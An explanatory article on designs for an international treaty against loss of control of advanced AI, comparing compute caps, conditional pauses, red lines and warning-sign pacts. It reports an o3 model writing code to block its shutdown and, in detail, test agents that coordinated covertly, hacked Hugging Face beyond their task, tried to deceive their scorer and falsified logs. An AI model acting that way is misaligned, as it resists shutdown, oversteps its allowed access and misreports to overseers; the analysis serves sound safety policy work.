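# A narrow international treaty on loss of control of advanced AI: design and feasibility

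## What loss of control means and what a treaty could do about it

A narrow international treaty on loss of control would be a binding agreement between states whose only purpose is to keep advanced AI systems under human control. As of 6 December 2026, no such treaty exists. The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make these models by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs score well on whatever the developer rewards. They do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour this process will produce. Companies increasingly run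 the models as agents, which are programs that use tools such as a command line or an internet connection to work through tasks over many steps with little supervision.

### Defining loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Both conditions are required, so a program that runs unwatched overnight but stops when commanded does not qualify.

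In misuse, by contrast, the danger comes from a person who is in control of the system. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, describes an experiment with a model built to design medicines. Researchers told it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and the model followed that instruction, producing 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. In an ordinary malfunction, an agent might lose track of a long job halfway through and hand in broken work, but somebody notices and fixes it or switches it off. Goldstein also cites a small-scale example of loss of control, a 2025 stress test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down.

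Loss of control and misuse can overlap. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a kind of malfunction, but they also acknowledge that someone might deliberately direct a system to escape human control, which looks a lot like misuse. For a treaty, how an episode began probably matters less than whether anyone can still end it.

There is also no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ on several points, including whether control can be regained. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, concerns humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it allows for recovery. Bengio and colleagues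 reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition that includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this would include faults that happen every day.

A second disagreement is over whether loss of control includes control that people give away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control to AI and AI systems actively undermining it. Bengio and colleagues set the passive kind aside in their discussion of loss of control. The active kind is easier to write into a treaty because inspectors can test whether a system resists shutdown, while it is hard to imagine a test for whether a society depends too much on AI.

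Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Until the middle of 2026, most of the evidence came from laboratory tests. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They also judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

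The research organisations METR and Redwood Research sent staff to OpenAI to reconstruct what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark named ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July one of them began leaving messages in the cache of a shared software store. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the cache to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

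Within hours the agents had a way to generate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they wrongly assumed the automated scorer would also read each transcript to check how the agent had obtained its flag. So they turned to deceiving the scorer, and they targeted Hugging Face mainly because it might hold clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record so that the log showed a different command from the one that had run.

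OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The incident meets the first half of the definition because the agents acted outside human oversight, on a large scale, and no one had told them to attack anyone.

The second half is less clear. The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date, but their aim was to pass a test. When they tampered with records, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was always about tricking the automated scorer, never people. The investigation did not cover whether the same agents would have done graver harm in other circumstances.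 On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the episode looks like deviation. It is good evidence that AI agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes, but much weaker evidence about whether they would resist a determined effort to stop them.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a darker conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra judges that, compared with the small-scale cheating known six months earlier, the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that by early 2027 frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, from which they could corrupt the monitoring and then the training of later models. A reader commenting on the essay suggests more simply that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it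 do so. The two interpretations are compatible, and the second is not very reassuring, because most tasks are easier to finish without interference. However, Cotra's forecast extrapolates from two points in time and assumes that abilities will keep growing extremely fast.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Experts disagree widely about the risk, and they have often answered different questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature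 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, each for some form of catastrophe.

More recent surveys use different measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 poll of 272 experts about the following five years. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if nobody takes new precautions. That category includes misuse, and a financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on a panel questioned in May and June 2026, uses a much higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.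 The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates also include every way AI might cause the deaths, not only loss of control.

Other researchers find such outcomes implausible, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The July break-in, which happened after all of these surveys, counts against the argument from monitoring. Grace and colleagues also asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The median answer was 10%, double the figure for AI advances in general. A specific cause cannot be more likely than a general one that includes it, so the wording evidently affected the answers, and a government cannot simply look up the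 risk that a treaty would reduce. But even a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, amounts to an expected loss of about 16 million lives.

### Why one state cannot remove the risk alone

The harm crosses borders. In July it took about three days for a test inside one company to become an attack on another company's servers, and the method did not require the two to be in the same country. Even if the United States banned dangerous training runs, it could still be harmed by a system trained elsewhere. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe arguing to Chinese researchers and officials in April 2026 that AI poses risks neither country can manage alone.

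The other obstacle is the fear of falling behind. Take two states, A and B, each of which can either race to build more capable AI or restrain itself. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state that takes a clear lead gains 10 points and the other loses 10. Racing also risks a loss of control, which would harm both states no matter which one caused it. In the first table, both believe this risk is modest, with an expected loss to each of 2 points if one state races and 5 if both do. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

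| Danger modest | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −12, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −12 | −5, −5 |

A is better off racing whatever B does. If B doesn't race, A gets 8 by racing instead of 0, and if B races, A gets −5 instead of −12. The same holds for B, so both race and get −5, although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both states believe that the race itself endangers them, and that this danger lowers each state's expected payoff by 15 points if one races and by 20 if both do.

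| Danger severe | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| **A races** | −5, −25 | −20, −20 |

If B restrains itself, A should now do the same, because A would lose more by racing than it would gain from a lead. If B races, A still does better to race, since −20 beats −25. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists usually call this an assurance game.

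In general, let *v* be the value of a lead (and the loss from falling behind), *d*₁ the danger when one state races, and *d*₂ the danger when both do. A state gains by racing against a restrained rival only if *v* > *d*₁, and against a racing rival only if *v* > *d*₂ − *d*₁, the extra danger that a second racer adds. A state that thought this extra danger was greater than *v* would hold back even if its rival raced.

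In the table where the danger seems modest, each party gains by cheating, so the treaty has to leave cheaters worse off. In the table where it seems severe, neither party wants to cheat if the other complies, so the treaty mainly has to give each good grounds to believe that the other is complying. If A fears the race and B does not, B races whatever A does, and A's best response is to race too.

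It is hard to tell from outside which table describes Washington and Beijing. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues polled put the five-year chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or states at 16.6%, which gives some support to the second table. The model also leaves out, among other things, that companies make many of the decisions and that states choose repeatedly. Repeated choices make cooperation easier if each state can see what the other did last time.

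### What a treaty is, and what "narrow" means

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must carry it out in good faith. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may be entitled to suspend or end the agreement. No world police force enforces treaties, but a state that breaks one has broken international law and is legally responsible to the other parties.

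A political commitment is a public undertaking that governments do not intend to be legally binding. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, from the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, which recognised particular risks from frontier AI, including issues of control. A government that ignores it risks at most its reputation. Political commitments are quicker to make than treaties but easier to drop. One might be enough in an assurance game, if both sides fear the race and can see what the other is doing, but it would not last long in a prisoner's dilemma.

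"Narrow" refers to the treaty's subject matter. Goldstein distinguishes malicious people who use AI to build weapons from models that deceive their makers and try to go rogue. A narrow treaty deals only with such models. It leaves out misuse, trade, rights and most military uses. The reasoning, which some dispute, is that rivals can agree more easily when a treaty covers fewer issues.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: a system has the abilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them, and people deploy it where it has the access to do harm. States could agree to limit those abilities, test for that tendency and set rules on access, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on machines that can reach the internet.

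Limits on ability need a measurable quantity, and the usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is attractive for a treaty because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because very large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which can be physically counted.

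The amount of computing used in a model's initial training is an imperfect measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinement after initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so a model can become more capable while that amount stays the same. It also matters when a treaty's duties begin. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July attack primarily to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a treaty whose duties began at public release would not have applied to that prototype.

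## The agreements proposed so far

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several designs for an international agreement on advanced AI. Most set a limit on training compute, an imperfect measure, but differ on what should happen when a developer reaches it. One draft bans all training above the limit, while another lets training continue until government testers object. The most detailed draft would stop almost all progress in general-purpose AI, including research that needs very little compute.

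### A fixed cap on compute (2023)

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains one of the first full treaty texts. The fourteen-article "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" borrows from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

The text sets two compute thresholds. States must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military, above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, states must require developers to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they take.

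Both numbers are low. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use six times as much compute as the cap allows. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach the Danger Threshold in under 18 hours at a realistic speed. The ban covers possession and use, with no exception for existing systems, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. MIRI's *Summary* of a later draft names GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

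Another problem is that the treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a company could argue that those operations don't count.

The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Miotti expects them to lower the thresholds as better algorithms get more out of each operation. The parties would also negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful systems and take over adjusting the thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. The treaty otherwise has no end date, and a state may leave with six months' notice.

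The agreement's verification provisions are weak. States report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and promise to negotiate a protocol for independent inspectors. They report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The emergency provisions are more practical. Each state must develop and regularly test a plan for halting a training run in progress or cutting off access to a dangerous model. These plans would be useful in a loss of control even if every other article failed.

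The treaty enters into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without slowing anyone's AI development. A low threshold lets a treaty take effect quickly, but it doesn't address the fear of falling behind, since a state that stayed out could keep racing to develop advanced AI.

### Pausing when the testers object (2025)

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023, found suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and recommended their own design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. The treaty is a list of provisions without finished articles, so some of what follows is interpretation.

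In this design, a developer may train a model above the compute threshold, but the model must be tested during its development. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, choose the threshold, decide how to count compute and may add other measures. The institutes or other public bodies test each model at intervals the institutes approve, with some access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, the state concerned must make sure that development pauses.

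Scholefield and colleagues add more familiar kinds of regulation to this core. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. States would check on one another by monitoring the trade in AI chips, looking for data centres from a distance and allowing inspections, possibly by an international body.

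The provisions are unclear about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause begins when the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. The provisions also leave open what happens to a model that the institutes cannot show to be either safe or unsafe. This could easily be the usual case, since the UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The review reports a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, though they admit that nobody can yet supply the ideal kind. The treaty would partly address the problem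 by allowing institutes to demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay below a set limit.

A second gap, which matters more between rivals, is that the deepest tests need access to company secrets, and an institute may only get that access for models developed in its own country. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese institute's results for Chinese models, and China would have to do the same for American ones. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty needs both countries to take part to be effective.

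Other designs, including a framework convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would let a joint international laboratory build AI systems that companies may not. The conditional treaty has no such exemption, and ideally it would apply to military and government projects as well as private ones. It covers malicious use and ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control. It does not specify how long it lasts or how a party can leave. A pause presumably ends when the institutes change their minds.

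### Halting the approach to superintelligence (2025–2026)

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a much longer draft in November 2025, and MIRI summarised it in May 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and historical precedents. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, before somebody builds superintelligence. They want to postpone superintelligence until that changes, potentially for decades.

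Article I bans the parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the practical limits are on compute.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list |
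| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The agreement also creates a Coalition Technical Body, which can grant exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. People may keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight, so Scher and colleagues consider it unrealistic to stop their use. Instead, they try to prevent large modifications to these models. They also close the loophole in the 2023 treaty's unit of compute by counting either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

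The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold as Miotti and Wasil's, but by the time this ban was proposed, that much compute could train a more capable model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 achieved roughly what 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have achieved in late 2023.

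The same trend explains the most controversial part of the draft. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If the requirement falls to a third every year, the same system would take 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years, and nobody would have to report the run. Miotti and Wasil propose to keep lowering the cap. That works for a while, but the cap would reach their Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP after a little over six years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to train a dangerous system. Progress can also jump. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

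So Article VIII restricts the research itself. It covers these kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many sites so that it escapes monitoring
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body sorts such work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. Nobody may fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it as the only way to make the limit on compute last.

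The parties must also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. This limit follows from the thresholds. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so an owner of unmonitored chips could break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the outright ban applies.

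Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, which initially includes only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

An earlier version gave smaller countries much more say. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a UN-style agency. All parties would have voted in its conference, and its 15-member council would have decided most matters by majority. If the agency did not respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Under the later draft, a run needs signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector.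 The later draft argues that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent, and that the two countries would have an outsized say anyway.

The change makes inspections easier to block, a drawback the commentary does not discuss at length. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, now needs the Council's consensus, so each of the two members can veto an inspection of itself. Under the earlier version, a majority of the council could have sent inspectors in. The later draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence-based checks, with full access to the Technical Body's information.

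The agreement has no end date. Restrictions might lift once alignment research had succeeded for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and the world had strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored development project. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters. If other measures fail, parties may sabotage or attack facilities working towards superintelligence. MIRI does not expect states to accept all this at once and sketches a gradual path that starts with modest exchanges of information.

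Scher and colleagues argue that states must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control how people run it, which is far more intrusive. Their draft concentrates on training. They assumed, as of August 2025, that running existing models would not bring superintelligence much closer.

Events have since weakened that assumption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running a test on a model that OpenAI had already trained. If the agreement had entered into force after that training, it is not clear that any article would have forbidden the test. This doesn't refute the draft, since a halt that began in 2025 would probably have prevented the model from being built. But a government adopting the text today would be adopting limits designed for weaker models.

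### Red lines and warning signs (2024–2026)

Other proposals begin with behaviour. The best known came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, sets five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or better versions, unless people explicitly approve and take part.
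- None should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The first, second and fifth red lines concern loss of control. The one on weapons concerns misuse, and the one on cyberattacks can concern either. The red line on copying forbids an ability, so a system could breach it without ever copying itself, and an inspector would need to test for that ability before deployment. The red line on power forbids conduct, so an inspector would need a record of what the system did.

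To enforce the lines, IDAIS asks states to register models and training runs above thresholds of compute or capability that it does not specify. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. The statement also calls for multilateral institutions and agreements that can enforce the lines, but it does not describe how they would work or how long they would last.

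The signatories are influential on both sides. The participants listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day and that the officials were enthusiastic. Their response is encouraging but does not commit them to anything. The group has since changed its emphasis. A later statement, described in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, gives priority to cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentions loss of control among the challenges still to come.

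The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader and less specific. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment but does not propose specific red lines. The organisers say they did not centre the text on extinction because most of the heads of state and organisations they approached would not have signed. That choice probably helped them build a large coalition, but it also left open what the coalition wants to forbid. Governments have not reached such an agreement, with less than four weeks of 2026 left.

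By the time a system crosses a red line defined by a dangerous ability, it already has that ability. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests an earlier checkpoint. Once a model passed an "early-warning threshold", states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before any further training.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, builds a whole pact around that idea. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on a list of warning signs. When the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow down or stop before anyone reached it. The candidates for the list include:

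- fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of compute
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing

The July break-in fits the second sign well because it included an attempt to deceive an automated scorer. A pact of this kind could plausibly have led to a slowdown last summer, whereas the compute caps depend on the size of the training run. But the list has no figures, and two governments could argue for a long time about how sophisticated an attempt at manipulation has to be to count.

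Wagman treats the problem as an assurance game. Since perfect verification is impossible, the pact should make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice. Wagman's *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026) had already proposed a framework modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and whose risk group Wagman once chaired. The Task Force, which is not based on a treaty, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat those countries with more caution. It is doubtful that such pressure would move the United States or China, because both are much harder to shut out than the countries usually listed.

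### Narrow in purpose, sweeping in effect

People call an agreement narrow either because it has a single purpose or because it restricts very little. MIRI's agreement is narrow only in the first sense. Its purpose, to stop anyone from building superintelligence too soon, is about the narrowest of any draft here, but it also restricts the most. A well-funded university laboratory might have to move its chips into a monitored building, engineers could not design more efficient AI chips, and some computer scientists could not publish their work. MIRI argues that the narrow purpose requires these broad restrictions, because if nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, a ban on that outcome has to cover everything that might lead to it.

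Miotti and Wasil's treaty is similar but less extreme. Its preamble mentions misuse as well as uncontrolled AI, and its cap applies to every large model regardless of purpose, but the treaty does not restrict research. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, covers many dangers and forbids no training run in advance.

The confusion matters in negotiations because a diplomat who offers "a narrow treaty against superintelligence" could mean a few extra tests before large training runs or an end to most research on AI chips. A government might reject the first because it thinks it is being offered the second. None of the proposals is narrow in the strict sense of covering only loss of control. Wagman's comes fairly close, since it excludes privacy, censorship and military use, on which the two powers will not agree soon, but it also covers biological and cyber harm.

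| Proposal | Object | Trigger | Parties | Verification | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti with Wasil, 2023 | Ban on AI above a compute cap, and on human-level AI at any size | 10²¹ FLOP for regulation, 10²⁴ for the ban | Open to all states; any two can bring it into force | States report their own chips; inspections still to be negotiated | No end date; an agency may lift the cap; 6 months' notice to leave |
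| IDAIS, 2024 | Five forbidden abilities and behaviours | Crossing a line; registration above thresholds left open | Not specified | National registers; international audit of national rules | Not specified |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Pause for models with unacceptable risk, including misuse | Compute threshold set by safety institutes, then their verdict | Must include the United States and China | Model tests, cloud reporting, chip monitoring, inspections | Not specified |
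| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Red lines for governments to choose | None set | All governments | Demanded but not described | Deadline for agreement: end of 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Prevention of superintelligence | 10²² FLOP for monitoring, 10²⁴ for the ban; listed research topics | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Chip tracking, on-site monitoring, interviews with researchers, intelligence | Unlimited; 12 months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters to leave |
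| Wagman, 2026 | Slowing or pausing before catastrophic abilities appear | Agreed warning signs | United States and China | Enough detection to make cheating costly | No permanent limit; pauses depend on the signs |

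## Deciding how much the treaty should cover

The scope of a treaty largely determines who will object to it and what inspectors will need to see. The case for covering loss of control and nothing else rests on four claims:

- Rivals share an interest in keeping AI under control even while they compete over it.
- Every subject that stays out of the text removes somebody's reason to refuse.
- A short list of duties is easier to check than a long one.
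- An early success makes later agreements easier.

### Whether rivals share the interest

No state gains when a rival loses control of a dangerous system, because the harm crosses borders. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, calls this "shared exposure" and contrasts it with the trade war, in which the two sides made opposing demands.

That is hard to dispute, but the rivals may still race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race. They also quote a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. In the model from the first section, two states that sincerely fear the danger can still race if they value a lead more, so a shared fear alone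 is not enough to make a treaty hold.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, but they expect it might start if talk of a race takes hold. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, published a much less charitable view, that Beijing favours arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. It is at least plausible that Beijing favours arms control because it is behind, since limits on the front-runner help whoever is catching up.

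At the first American–Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that concern about extreme risks is no longer limited to the American side. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to Anthropic's.

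*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four dangers on which the major powers are converging: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. It calls the last the most debated and the hardest to define.

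This is awkward for a treaty on loss of control alone. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, which is a misuse problem. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the talks cover a short list of topics: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable systems. It doesn't list runaway AI by name. If shared interest alone decided the scope, misuse by terrorists might well come first. The best argument for starting with loss of control is that rules against misuse have to govern who may use a model, which soon raises the issues of open-weight release and state hacking, where the two countries' interests conflict.

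A single purpose also makes it easier to decide when the limits should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that states may want to limit AI for different reasons, such as rogue systems, military instability, engineered pandemics or unemployment. Two governments that sign the same cap for different reasons could later disagree about when it is safe to lift it.

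### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The main precedent for limiting what a treaty covers is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but could still test underground.

For years, the Soviet Union and the Western powers each tied a nuclear test ban to conditions the other would not accept. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that the Soviet proposal of 1955 was part of a disarmament plan that would have closed all foreign military bases. President Eisenhower's 1957 offer required international inspections and a halt to the production of nuclear weapons material. In March 1959, Britain and the United States stopped insisting on a complete disarmament pact, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

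The remaining issue was inspections. Governments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but telling a small underground test from an earthquake might require a visit to the site, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, but the US government wanted more. By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn even that offer, so the negotiators turned to a ban limited to the three environments that needed no inspections and finished it in ten days.

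The treaty entered into force about two months after the signing. Before the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Fallout declined significantly afterwards, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

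The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and kept testing for about three decades. President Kennedy had won the support of the American military chiefs by promising them an aggressive underground testing programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. According to Kimball and Boese, the treaty also eased public pressure for further agreements because it removed the most visible part of the arms race. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

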